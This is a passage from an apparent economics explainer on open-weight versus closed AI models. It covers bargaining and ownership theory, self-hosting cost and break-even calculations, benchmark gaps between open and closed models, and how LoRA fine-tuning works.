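| Equal profits (egalitarian) | 58% | $173 | $173 |
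| Largest product of the two profits (Nash) | 62% | $187 | $162 |
| Largest total profit (utilitarian) | 67% | $200 | $150 |
| Same fraction of each side's best profit (Kalai–Smorodinsky) | 70% | $210 | $140 |
| Generalist dictates it | 100% | $300 | $0 |

Even a specialist that could dictate the split would give up a third of the revenue, because if it kept everything, the generalist would build nothing and the specialist would make only $150. A generalist that could dictate the split would take everything in this example, but it would share if the specialist could improve the model more cheaply than the generalist could. Laufer and colleagues offer the solutions between these two extremes as standards for a good agreement, and don't claim that real companies follow them.

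Neither side earns anything if they fail to agree, which assumes that the specialist has no other model to use. If the specialist could earn $160 with an open-weight model, it would reject any split that left it with less, including the split that produces the largest total profit.

The specialist may also decide not to adapt the model. Suppose it keeps 40% of the revenue, and the unaltered model would bring in $1,000, so its share would be $400. If putting the product on sale costs less than $400, the specialist will take part. It will be a "contributor" if an extra dollar spent on adaptation raises revenue by more than $2.50, and otherwise a "free-rider" that sells the model as it is. If putting the product on sale costs more than $400, the specialist "abstains" when adaptation doesn't pay. When adaptation does pay, the outcome depends on whether enough of it would eventually cover the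 cost.

These results show what a binding revenue share could achieve. API customers, who pay by the token, seldom have one.

### When everyone can hold the same weights

Escaping hold-up doesn't guarantee a firm a profit, because its competitors can download the same model. In *Profiting from technological innovation*, Teece (1986) asked why innovators often earn so little from their inventions. Teece argued that when imitation is easy, the profit may go to the owners of complementary assets, the other things needed to make money from the invention, such as factories, distribution or customer relationships. A revised version, *Capturing Value from Technological Innovation*, uses the classic example of EMI, a British company in the music business that developed the CT scanner and then lost the market to followers.

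Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, in *Old Moats for New Models*, apply Teece's argument to AI developers. They list six complementary assets:

- computing for training
- the capacity to run models for users
- safety and governance procedures
- benchmarks
- training data that isn't public
- feedback from users that improves the model

They expect control of these assets to keep the market concentrated even if developers publish their models' weights. In one precedent they cite, Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk still dominate synthetic insulin more than two decades after the patents on its formulation expired.

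In 2023, the weights of Meta's Llama model leaked online a week after the company began taking applications for access, which provided a test of ownership theory in AI. By the end of that year, 30% of the new language models from start-ups and academic groups were built on Llama or its direct descendants. The leak clearly helped people who wanted to adapt a model, but closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google continued to spread.

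In about 2024, Azoulay and colleagues thought the best hope for open models might be a "rogue" technology giant that published weights to help its other businesses. They had Meta in mind. Free weights could attract talented staff or raise demand for services the company sells alongside them. This gives a developer a reason to keep improving a model that earns nothing itself, an incentive the $20 example left out. Other developers, including DeepSeek, have since published weights, so open release now depends less on one company.

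Their argument is about who can build the next model. A small firm that only wants to use the current one needs different complementary assets, but the same reasoning applies. Suppose ten bookkeeping practices in a town each spend $200 a month on a typical client's accounts, and an open-weight model cuts that to $140. If clients can easily switch to another practice, competition will push the price down towards $140, and the clients will get most of the gain.

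A practice with ten years of carefully labelled restaurant accounts could fine-tune the model on them and cut its cost for restaurants to $120. It could then charge just under $140 and keep nearly $20 per client, because its rivals can copy the model but not the records. A loyal client base or a hard-to-get professional licence could have the same effect.

In this example, competition also limits what a firm can expect to gain by owning. If all ten practices rented a closed model for $10 per client more than the open-weight one costs to run, the price would settle near $150. If they all switched to the open-weight model, each would save $10 per client, and competition would force them to pass that saving on to clients too. A practice that switched early would keep the $10 only until the others followed. Owning may therefore take money from the model supplier without leaving much of it with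 the firm. If processors are scarce, some of the money will go to the companies that rent them out.

The firm may also depend on someone else for another essential asset. Hart and Moore extend the yacht example by dividing the yacht into a galley and a hull, each useless without the other. If the chef owns the galley and the skipper owns the hull, each can hold up the other, so Hart and Moore conclude that one person should own both. A bookkeeping practice that holds its model's weights but keeps its clients' records in another company's software is like the chef who owns only the galley. If the practice can't get the records out, that company can demand a share of the gain.

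### What an employee controls

An employer can hold up an employee much as a supplier can hold up a firm. Say a claims handler could learn methods that are useful only with the employer's system, which would take $30 worth of effort and bring in $50. If the handler expects the employer to keep half of the $50, the effort isn't worthwhile, because the handler would get only $25. Whether the employer rents or owns the model makes no difference, because the employee doesn't control it in either case.

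AI may also weaken an employee's existing bargaining position. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, use property rights theory to compare local managers with a central headquarters. A café manager knows what the neighbourhood likes, and headquarters can't take that knowledge away. In their model, the manager should therefore own the café's equipment, since this gives the manager more reason to keep learning. If an AI system can record the manager's knowledge, headquarters can own both the equipment and the knowledge. Central ownership is then certain to produce more in total if

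λ > 1 + 3α

where λ is how many times more a manager's effort adds when headquarters coordinates the cafés, and α is the fraction of the effort's value that the manager could get alone. If α is 0.2, λ has to exceed 1.6. Total output may rise in this case while the manager's bargaining position gets worse, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that people may then invest less in their own skills. Their argument concerns AI that can do all the cognitive work humans can, so it applies only in part to a firm that uses AI for a few tasks.

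An employer that fine-tunes a model on its staff's work gets a similar advantage on a smaller scale. The claims handler's corrections become part of weights the employer holds, and a less experienced replacement may be able to use them. It isn't always obvious who should own such a record. Beraja and Yuchtman (2025) argue in *Generalized Disruption* that AI is unsettling property rights more widely.

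*Endogenous Firm Ownership in General Equilibrium* (Gans, 2025) suggests that outside investors will usually outbid employees for a stake in the firm. Suppose a firm earns $90 and needs a manager, a skilled worker and some equipment. If an outsider owns the equipment, each of the three parties can hold out for $30. If the manager owns it, the manager and the worker get $45 each. Ownership therefore raises the manager's earnings by $15, from $30 to $45, but raises the outsider's by $30, from nothing, so the outsider is willing to bid more. The worker earns $15 less if the outsider buys than if the manager does, despite having no part in the sale.

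In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Goldfarb replies to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig that knowledge can also move from headquarters to local owners. Much of a franchise's expertise is in marketing and supply chains, and belongs to headquarters. With AI, a restaurant owner could forecast demand and manage stock without a head office. Goldfarb adds that competition between models, including open ones, would limit the power of their developers.

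AI could therefore make it cheaper for an employee to leave and work independently, which would help in pay negotiations even if the employee stayed. A rented model could do this too, though an open-weight one would leave a freelancer less exposed to a supplier's later demands. But every other would-be freelancer can download the same model, so threatening to leave will help most when the employee's clients would follow.

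## Cost calculations: when running a model beats renting one

A firm that runs its own model depends less on its supplier, but it pays for a machine even when the machine is idle. A firm that rents pays only for the tokens it uses, so which option costs less depends mainly on how heavily the firm would use the machine.

### The cost of a token

The cost of a million tokens from a self-hosted model is

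c = (K + E + S) / (Q × u)

K is the monthly cost of the hardware, either rent or the purchase price divided by the months of service. E is electricity and S is staff time. Q is the number of tokens, in millions, that the machine could process in a month, and u is utilisation, the share of that capacity the firm uses.

Suppose a firm pays $30,000 for hardware that lasts three years, so K is $833. Running at full capacity during office hours, the machine processes 139.4 million tokens a month and uses $21 of electricity. With no staff time, a million tokens cost $6.13. If the firm uses only a tenth of that capacity, the cost rises to about $60. If an employee also spends ten hours a month maintaining the machine, at $60 an hour, the cost rises to about $103.

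Owning becomes cheaper than renting when the firm uses more than (K + E + S)/p million tokens a month, where p is the supplier's price per million tokens. At a price of $10, the threshold is 85 million tokens a month without staff time and 145 million with it. The second figure is more than this machine can produce. A law office that sends the model 3,000-word contracts and gets 300-word replies would have to process about 19,000 contracts a month to use 85 million tokens.

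### Batching, and why a busy host is cheaper

To produce each token, a processor has to read the model's weights from memory, and when it serves only one request, it spends most of its time on this reading. If 50 requests are waiting, it can batch them, reading the weights once to produce the next token of all 50 replies. The machine's hourly cost hardly changes, so the cost per token falls steeply.

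Patil (2026), in *Beyond Per-Token Pricing*, measured the effect on an H100, a data-centre processor made by Nvidia, at a rental price of $6.98 an hour. Each request contained 512 tokens and asked for 256 in reply. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model:

| Requests per second | Cost per million output tokens | Wait for the first token (slowest 1% of requests) |
|---|---|---|
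| 1 | $7.60 | 0.05 seconds |
| 10 | $0.79 | 0.08 seconds |
| 25 | $0.37 | 0.26 seconds |
| 50 | $0.32 | 1.0 seconds |
| 200 | $0.31 | 7.4 seconds |

At one request a second, the processor produces about 0.92 million tokens an hour, so at $6.98 an hour, a million tokens cost about $7.60. Above 50 requests a second, the processor is full, and extra requests only lengthen the queue. When Patil repeated the test on the A100, an older and cheaper processor, a lightly loaded machine still cost 7 to 11 times as much per token as a busy one.

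Even one request a second is far more than a small office sends. Twenty people making ten requests an hour each send 200 an hour, or one every 18 seconds. They would get about 51,000 tokens for their $6.98, which comes to $136 per million. A standard result in queueing theory, Little's law, shows how little there is to batch:

N = λW

The average number of requests in progress, N, is the number that arrive per second, λ, multiplied by the seconds each one takes, W. Here λ is 0.056 and W is about 2, so N is about 0.1. The processor is idle about nine-tenths of the time and rarely has two requests to process together.

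Large hosts also pay much less for their processors. SemiAnalysis' *gpt-oss 120B · Performance per Dollar* puts the cost of owning an H100 at $1.17 an hour for the biggest cloud companies, based on a July 2026 survey. At that rate, gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, costs $0.44 per million tokens when the processor handles about 8 requests at once and $0.12 when it handles 64. The cost falls to $0.03 on the newer B200. Handling more requests at once slows each reply on the H100 from 216 tokens a second to 117, which is still much faster than anyone can read.

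Long documents reduce the benefit of running your own model. In *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs*, Knoop and Holtmann (2026) tested consumer graphics cards that a small firm could buy. An RTX 5090 running a small model produced 4,678 tokens a second for 64 short requests at once, but only 411 for eight requests that each included 8,000 tokens of documents, which would be closer to a law office's workload.

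Online calculators usually leave out utilisation, the share of a machine's capacity that a firm uses. Patil, who has released a free alternative, surveyed more than fifteen and found that over 90% took only the model and the number of tokens as inputs. A calculation that treats the machine as always busy understates the cost by a factor of 1/u, where u is utilisation, so a firm that uses a tenth of its capacity would face ten times the estimated cost. A vendor's calculator may help a firm find a machine worth pricing, but its estimate of the saving is close to worthless unless it includes the firm's own utilisation.

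### Break-even times for nine models

Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues (2025), in *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment*, compared nine open-weight models with five closed ones. For each open-weight model, they chose suitable processors and estimated how many tokens these would produce during a month of working hours. They then worked out what a closed supplier would charge for the same tokens, counting a third of them at the input price and two thirds at the output price. The break-even time is

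T = hardware price / (monthly API bill − monthly electricity)

Some of their results follow, with the last two columns in months.

| Open-weight model | Hardware | Price | Tokens per month | Break-even against GPT-5 | Break-even against Claude 4 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 1 RTX 5090 | $2,000 | 114.0 million | 2.5 | 0.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1 A100 | $15,000 | 120.4 million | 17.8 | 2.3 |
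| gpt-oss-120B | 2 A100s | $30,000 | 139.4 million | 30.9 | 3.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 4 A100s | $60,000 | 253.4 million | 34.0 | 4.3 |
| Kimi-K2 | 16 A100s | $240,000 | 506.9 million | 69.3 | 8.7 |

Pan and colleagues put the break-even time at a few months for small models, two years for medium ones and five years for large ones. But the choice of closed model matters about as much as size. Claude 4 Opus cost nearly eight times as much as GPT-5 on their mix of tokens, so even the largest machine pays for itself within nine months when compared with Claude 4 Opus.

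There are two small inconsistencies. The text gives 160 working hours a month, but the token figures imply 176. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro have the same listed prices, but their break-even times differ by about a tenth.

The assumption that the hardware is fully used matters much more. Pan and colleagues recommend small models to firms that use fewer than 10 million tokens a month and expect them to break even within 0.3 to 3 months. But those times assume 95 to 127 million tokens a month. At 10 million, a firm that ran Qwen3-30B instead of renting GPT-5 would need about 29 months to recover the price of the graphics card, rather than 2.5.

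Pan and colleagues err in the other direction on capacity. They put the output of two A100s running gpt-oss-120B at 220 tokens a second, which is plausible if the machine handles only a few requests at a time. Patil got 2,347 tokens a second from two A100s with Mixtral 8x7B, which uses more than twice as many weights for each token. The machine in Pan and colleagues' calculation is therefore always busy but hardly batches requests, rather like one program working through a long queue by itself. A machine serving an office with many users would have a higher capacity and a much lower utilisation.

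The assumed mix of tokens also favours owning. Many office tasks involve reading a long document and writing a short answer, and suppliers charge several times more for output than for input. If two thirds of the tokens were input, GPT-5 would cost $4.17 per million instead of $7.08, and the break-even time for gpt-oss-120B would rise from 31 months to 54. The true increase is probably smaller, because a model processes input faster than it generates output, so the machine could handle more tokens.

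The hardware price covers the processors but not the rest of the computer, and Pan and colleagues leave staffing and maintenance to future work. Without these costs, the gpt-oss-120B machine breaks even in 22 months against a closed model at $10 per million tokens. Ten hours of staff time a month at $60 an hour would raise this to 39 months, and 23 hours would wipe out the saving. *How Caktus Runs and Uses Local Models* (McNulty and Copeland, 2026) describes some of this work at a small software firm, which tested models from two developers, wrote configurations for each and installed corrected templates because the official ones had bugs.

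API prices may also change before the machine has paid for itself. Pan and colleagues used prices of $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens for Claude 4 Opus. By January 2026, Knoop and Holtmann listed a later version, Opus 4.5, at $5 and $25. At those prices, the break-even time for gpt-oss-120B would triple to about 12 months. But prices for top models can rise too. GPT-5 cost $1.25 and $10, while Patil gives $5 and $30 for GPT-5.5 in June 2026.

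If the $10 price fell by 30% a year, the machine would take 36 months to break even. If the price halved every year, it would never break even, because the total savings would level off at about $24,000. But an owner can install better models on the same machine as developers release them, so the machine may become more useful as it ages.

### The same machine against hosted access

Comparing a self-hosted open-weight model with a closed one combines the decision to use an open-weight model with the decision to buy a machine to run it. A firm can use the model without buying a machine by paying a host. OpenRouter's *OpenAI: gpt-oss-120b* listed 20 hosts for that model in late November 2026. The hosts' prices ranged from $0.11 to $0.68 per million tokens, based on Pan and colleagues' mix of tokens.

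The next table compares the $30,000 machine with several alternatives at 139.4 million tokens a month. The prices for GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro date from June 2026, and the price for GPT-5 nano, a small closed model, dates from January.

| Alternative to owning | Price per million tokens | Monthly bill | Saving from owning, after $21 of electricity | Time to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
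| GPT-5.5 | $21.67 | $3,020 | $2,999 | 10 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $11.00 | $1,533 | $1,512 | 20 months |
| Closed model at $10 | $10.00 | $1,394 | $1,373 | 22 months |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $8.67 | $1,208 | $1,187 | 25 months |
| Most expensive gpt-oss-120B host | $0.68 | $95 | $74 | 34 years |
| GPT-5 nano | $0.28 | $39 | $18 | 136 years |
| gpt-oss-120B host at $0.23 | $0.23 | $32 | $11 | Over 200 years |
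| Cheapest gpt-oss-120B host | $0.11 | $15 | −$6 | Never |

A firm that moves from the $10 closed model to the $0.23 host cuts its monthly bill from $1,394 to $32 without buying anything. Buying the machine would then save only another $11 a month, so it would wear out long before it paid for itself. The electricity alone costs more than the cheapest host's whole fee. Almost all of the saving comes from using the open-weight model rather than from owning the machine. This assumes gpt-oss-120B does the job well enough, which is doubtful for demanding work.

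Even with better batching, the firm would need an enormous amount of work to justify the purchase. If the machine produced 2,200 tokens a second instead of 220, it would still take more than eight years of office hours to break even against the $0.23 host. If the machine ran day and night, it would take about two years, but the firm would have to keep it as busy as a host would, using 5.8 billion tokens a month.

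The result is similar for more recent models. gpt-oss-120B came out in August 2025, and a firm choosing today would probably want something newer. *What Open Technology Tells us about the Costs of AI*, an unfinished draft from early 2026, gives rough prices for servers that can run compressed versions of two other open-weight models, and the prices Google's cloud charges for access to them. Dividing the server price by 36 months and then by the hosted price gives the monthly volume at which owning breaks even, excluding electricity and staff costs.

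| Model | Server price | Hosted price per million tokens, on the same mix | Tokens needed per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | $15,000–20,000 | $0.85 | 490–650 million |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | $150,000–200,000 | $1.31 | 3.2–4.3 billion |

Hosted prices may rise, as DeepSeek's own charges did in August 2026. If the hosted price of DeepSeek V3.2 quadrupled, owning would break even at 0.8 to 1.1 billion tokens a month, still around a hundred times what Pan and colleagues expect a small firm to use.

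GPT-5 nano, a small closed model, costs about as much as hosted gpt-oss-120B, so a firm could get most of the same saving without open weights. Some of the apparent benefit of open weights therefore comes from not paying for a top model. Village's *Closed AI models now dominate the price-performance frontier* (2026) supports this. On the company's own capability score, an open-weight model was the best buy at 41% of budgets in June 2026 but at only 3% by the end of October. Competition from open-weight models may be one reason small closed models are so cheap.

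### The rise in hardware prices

Memory and other computer hardware became more expensive in 2026, so older break-even estimates are too short for anyone buying now. Pan et al. and Knoop and Holtmann both priced an RTX 5090 at $2,000. Break-even time rises in proportion to the hardware price, so a 30% price increase would lengthen the 22 months in the example to 28.

Hosts also pay more when hardware prices rise, but they spread the increase over far more tokens, so the gap in cost per token between a busy host and a little-used office server widens. A 30% rise adds $9,000 to the cost of the $30,000 machine, or $250 a month over three years. That is about $18 per million tokens for a firm that uses a tenth of the machine's office-hours capacity, and four cents per million for a host that processes 5.8 billion tokens a month on the same machine.

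A firm that bought its machine before the price rose avoids the increase. But if the machine's resale value has also risen, the firm gives up more money by keeping it.

### When local deployment wins

When a firm already has a suitable computer and wouldn't sell it, K is effectively zero. Knoop and Holtmann measured electricity costs for a small model on one RTX 5090 at between $0.0015 and $0.14 per million tokens, depending mostly on document length. All but the cheapest hosts of gpt-oss-120B charge more. A firm that uses 10 million tokens a month would pay $2.30 to a host charging $0.23 per million, so running the model itself would save less than the cost of three minutes of an employee's time at $60 an hour. At this scale, the firm may as well choose based on convenience or privacy.

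A card bought for the purpose needs much heavier use to pay for itself. In Knoop and Holtmann's calculation, an RTX 5090 breaks even against GPT-5 nano in 292 days at 30 million tokens a day, but in 8,772 days (24 years) at one million a day. They describe 30 million tokens a day as moderate use by a small team, although over a month it comes to 90 times the limit in Pan and colleagues' definition of a small firm's workload. A $500 card breaks even in 73 days at the higher volume and six years at the lower one. These calculations leave out the cost of staff and the rest of the computer, and assume short requests.

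Mohammad, Ray and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Economically Viable for Industry Deployment?*, reached a far more favourable result for very small models. They fine-tuned and ran models of one to eight billion weights on the Tesla T4, a data-centre card from 2018, and calculated the break-even point in requests:

N = (cost of fine-tuning + cost of setting up) / (API cost per request − local cost per request)

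The smallest Llama model broke even after 14 requests and the largest after 43. But even if each request saved ten cents, 14 requests would recover only $1.40, so the calculation can't include the price of a graphics card or more than a minute or two of anyone's time. The calculation applies to a firm that already has the card and the skills. The measurements are more useful than the break-even figures. Compressing each weight to four bits cut the energy per request by 57% to 61%, usually with little loss of quality, though one model's chat score fell by 9.5%. Fine-tuning the smallest model took 0.039 kilowatt-hours, which costs less than a cent.

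A specialised model can be cheaper still. *Analytical Queries for Unstructured Data* (2025) estimates that RetinaNet, which detects objects in pictures, costs nearly 3,000 times less per image on a rented H100 than through an API. The estimate ignores upkeep and assumes that the H100 handles 1,770 images a second. At that rate, a firm with 10,000 photographs would finish in six seconds and save about $23, less than the cost of setting the model up, while a firm that checks millions of photographs a day would save thousands of dollars daily.

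Steady, heavy use is the clearest case for self-hosting on cost alone. In *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026), the developers of a large conversational assistant estimate that a closed model would cost about $6 million a year at their volume, while running an open-weight model themselves costs about $200,000. The second figure excludes engineers' pay, but they argue that the gap would still be at least tenfold if it were included. They compare their costs with a closed model's list price rather than a host's price for the same open-weight model, so the estimate doesn't show how much of the saving comes from open weights and how much from self-hosting.

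Confidential data can justify buying a machine even when it costs more per token than renting a model. The software firm Caktus bought a workstation with two graphics cards in May 2026, partly because some of its clients forbid outside AI services. Without a local model, the firm would have to do those clients' work without AI, so it should compare the cost of the machine with the value of the time it saves. McNulty and Copeland give four reasons for the purchase, none of which is a lower bill: control of client data, the ability to build private AI features for clients, less dependence on suppliers' policies and prices, and adequate speed.

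If a client's rules allow it, a firm can rent a cloud processor instead of buying hardware and still keep its data away from AI companies. *What Open Technology Tells us about the Costs of AI* puts the cost of a processor that can run compressed models of up to 32 billion weights at about $500 a month. This falls to about $120 if the cloud company bills by the hour and the firm runs the machine only during 176 working hours a month. Renting also lets the firm find out how much it uses a model before buying hardware.

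Local deployment is the only option for people without a reliable internet connection, such as the East African farmers who use their phones to diagnose cassava disease.

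## Capability tests: how far open-weight models trail and what fine-tuning adds

An open-weight model saves money only if it can do the work. Epoch AI, a research group, combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The gpt-oss-120B model from the cost calculations scores 140.8, and GPT-5 nano, a small closed model that costs about the same to use, scores 141.0. GPT-5 scores 150.0 and GPT-5.5 scores 158.2. A firm that moves from GPT-5.5 to hosted gpt-oss-120B pays less partly because it gets a much weaker model.

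### The lag at the top

For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better than it. The average lag was four months. The average gap was 8 points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11), about the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

The test is generous to open-weight models. Epoch repeatedly resampled the benchmark results and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. If its central estimate had to be higher than the closed model's, the lag would be six months. An earlier Epoch analysis found an average lag of three months between January 2023 and October 2025, so open-weight models don't seem to be closing the gap.

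*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives more recent figures, on a scale that the testing company Artificial Analysis built to track progress over time. On 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese developer Moonshot, scored 337, a level that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

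Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. The lag then grew by a day every day because no better open-weight model followed. Lags measured on release day therefore understate the lag users face most of the time. They also vary a lot between models. Raschka puts them at 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Ergo.

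The gap in points depends heavily on the choice of tests. When Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 5 of its Intelligence Index in October, the gap between the best closed and open-weight models widened from 3 points to 12, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 46. Moonshot hadn't yet published Kimi's weights, however, and the best downloadable models that day scored 32, while Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper closed model, scored 36.

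One likely reason for the jump is that 60% of the new index relies on private questions or answers, which developers can't train on. *How far behind are open models?* found that open models lagged by 8 to 10 months on eight private benchmarks, but by only 4 to 6 months on nine public ones. Epoch also warns that public tests may make open-weight models look better than they are. But the new index is also harder. Artificial Analysis dropped 30 physics questions that seven leading models had answered correctly every time, and removing questions that leading models answer easily can widen a gap even if nobody has trained on them.

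Claude Opus 5.5 scores 58 only at maximum effort, which costs $10.04 per task. At low effort it costs $0.98 per task and scores 35, well below Kimi. A firm that wouldn't pay $10 per task therefore wouldn't lose the full 12 points by using open weights. But it would also have a cheaper closed option in GPT-6.1 Sol, which scores 55 at $1.27 per task.

Open-weight models can save less money than their token prices suggest. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, compares Kimi K3, the July 2026 predecessor of K3.1 Pro, with the closed GPT-5.6 Sol. Kimi K3 cost 60% as much per input token and half as much per output token, but 71% as much to run through the full set of Artificial Analysis tests. It was also less than half as fast.

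### A cluster, a server and a graphics card

Few small firms could run Kimi K3 themselves. It has 2.8 trillion weights, so even at four bits per weight it takes up 1.4 terabytes, more than twice the 0.64 terabytes of processor memory in a server with eight H100 processors. A small firm would normally use such a model through a host.

Mozilla estimated in September 2026 how much capability a user gives up by using less hardware. On version 4.1.1 of the Artificial Analysis index, the best open-weight model trailed the best closed model by 3 points. The best model that fitted on one server trailed it by 10 points, and the best on a single processor by 23.

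The last figure matters most to a firm that wants to run AI on one graphics card, but it is also the least certain. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* reports a score of 52 for the open-weight model of that name, which Alibaba released in August 2026. Kimi K3 scored 57 on its release, and Mozilla puts the closed leader 3 points ahead of it, at about 60. That is only 8 points above Qwen. Mozilla may have left out Qwen because it was so new, or because it needs compression to fit on a consumer card. At two bytes per weight, its 27 billion weights take up 54 gigabytes, and an RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes of memory.

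The next table compares four models that could fit on one such card, after compression, with the best closed model on the same version of the index. Scores from different versions aren't comparable.

| Date of score | Open-weight model | Its score | Best closed model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Qwen3 30B | 53 | 69 | 16 |
| August 2026 | Qwen3.8 27B | 52 | About 60 | About 8 |
| December 2026 | K2 Horizon 36B | 14 | At least 58 | At least 44 |
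| December 2026 | MiniCPM5 15B | 11 | At least 58 | At least 47 |

The December scores come from Artificial Analysis' article on MiniCPM5 (2026). The two December models are fast because they use only a few billion of their weights for each token, and they may not be the most capable models that fit on a card. But Meta's Muse Glimmer, with 30 billion weights, scored just 6. The new index emphasizes long tasks in coding, science and office work, and some of its tests give no credit for a partly correct result. A small model can do badly on these and still be good at reading a contract.

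Epoch estimates from 2025 data that a model running on one RTX 5090 matches the best closed models of 6 to 12 months earlier. For instance, the 32-billion-parameter EXAONE 4.0 scored 74% on a set of difficult science questions in July 2025, close to the 75% that OpenAI's o1 scored in December 2024. Epoch adds that the lag in real use may be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks.

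Alibaba's own results for Qwen3.8 27B would put the lag at about six months. In those results, the model beats Claude Opus 4.6, a leading closed model from February 2026, on one test of software engineering and one of computer use, according to 智东西's *刚刚，阿里Qwen3.8-27B开源！家用显卡可跑，能看图看视频* (2026), a Chinese technology news report. The scores are self-reported and come from selected tests, so they probably show the model at its best.

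A capable small model may also take a long time to answer. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things*, ran a compressed 17-gigabyte version on a laptop with 128 gigabytes of memory and on a small Nvidia desktop machine. Asked to draw a pelican on a bicycle, the model took 21 minutes and produced about 22,000 tokens of reasoning before 3,200 tokens of drawing. It defaults to the highest effort level, and a lower one would be faster. But the benchmark scores may depend on that reasoning, since Qwen used 160 million tokens on the Artificial Analysis tests, against a median of 43 million for models of its class.

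The one-card gap mainly matters to firms that can't send their data out or need to work offline. Other firms can use a much larger open-weight model through a hosting service, usually for less than the cost of buying a card.

### Where the gap is wide and where it is narrow

The gap also depends on the kind of work. These are some of the comparisons in Mozilla's report, where higher scores are better:

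| Kind of work | Test | Open-weight model | Closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building websites and interfaces | Frontend Code Arena | Kimi K3: 1,679, first place | Lower |
| Carrying out tasks through typed commands | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Kimi K3: 88.3 | GPT-5.6 Sol: 88.8 |
| Resolving real software problems | FrontierSWE | Kimi K3: 81.2 | Claude Fable 5: 86.6 |
| Professional knowledge work | GDPval-AA v2 | Kimi K3: 92 points lower | Claude Fable 5 |
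| Finding several facts in a million tokens of text | Multi-needle retrieval | DeepSeek V4-Pro: 41% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 89% |

The 92-point lead in professional work is on the Elo scale, which chess players also use. Under the standard formula, it means that graders would prefer Fable 5's work about 63% of the time:

1 / (1 + 10^(−92/400)) ≈ 0.63

That is a clear lead, but Kimi K3 would still win more than a third of comparisons. It also outscored Claude Opus 4.8, another leading closed model, so the closed models' advantage on this test came from the very best of them.

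The gap on long documents is larger, but it affects fewer users. The 3,000-word contracts in the earlier examples are far shorter than a million tokens. A law office would be more likely to notice the gap if it loaded the whole record of a large case and asked for every mention of a payment.

Mozilla describes the Kimi comparisons as mostly vendor-run. The website scores come from blind votes by developers on LMArena, and Artificial Analysis runs GDPval-AA, so the Terminal-Bench and FrontierSWE scores probably come from Moonshot. Mozilla itself campaigns for open models. Its chief technology officer has called the report partly advocacy, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

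Artificial Analysis' own tests support the claim of parity for some coding tasks but not others. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, the highest of any model in the October comparison. FrontierCode 2.0, a Cognition test whose tasks are private, measures whether the person in charge of a software project would accept a model's changes. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 46% on it, and the best open-weight model scored 28%. The gap was wider on scientific research tasks, where GPT-6 Astra scored 63% and Kimi K3.1 Pro 34%.

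Cybersecurity falls in between. GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch's cybersecurity index, scores about as well as closed models did half a year earlier, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

Mozilla also compares the length of tasks that models can finish, measured by how long a skilled person would need. It estimates that open-weight models are 4.4 months behind, so closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long. If a closed model can manage 12-hour tasks, an open-weight one can manage tasks of about 7 hours. Mozilla's conclusion that either kind of model will do for tasks under eight hours is too strong, because the measure counts tasks that a model completes only half the time.

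A lag affects the price ceiling only if it changes V_c − V_o, the difference between a task's value when a closed model does it and its value when an open-weight model does. If both models find every payment date in a contract, the difference for that task is zero, even if the closed model is much better at physics. A good open-weight model can probably now do a task that closed models did well a year ago, and perhaps so can one that runs on a single card. A firm whose customers expect the latest abilities will have to keep renting. In Mozilla's survey of developers, only 17% named insufficient performance as a challenge with open models, while 27% named infrastructure costs.

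### How fine-tuning works

A firm can narrow the gap on its own tasks by fine-tuning. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will spread in repetitive, specialised tasks, which are also the easiest to collect examples for. It also suggests that closed developers may gain an advantage elsewhere by training directly on users' feedback.

In full fine-tuning, the software shows the model an example, compares its answer with the correct one and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this for the other examples, usually going through the whole set several times. Training this way takes a lot of memory because the software stores several numbers for each weight. A common method needs 16 bytes per weight, so a model with eight billion weights would need 128 gigabytes, four times what an RTX 5090 has.

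Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in 2021, needs much less. It leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones, called an adapter.

Most of a language model's weights sit in large grids of numbers called matrices. Suppose one matrix, W, has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. Full fine-tuning would adjust all 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 of its weights. LoRA instead adds the product of two thin matrices:

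W′ = W + BA

B has 4,096 rows and r columns, and A has r rows and 4,096 columns. Their product is the same size as W, but the number of weights to train is only

4,096 × r + r × 4,096 = 8,192r

With r set to 8, A and B together have 65,536 weights, or 0.4% of the number in the original matrix. A condenses the 4,096 numbers entering the matrix into eight, and B turns those eight into a correction to the output. The correction can combine only eight patterns, but eight are often enough to teach a model a house style or a new way of sorting documents. A larger r allows more complicated changes but takes more memory.

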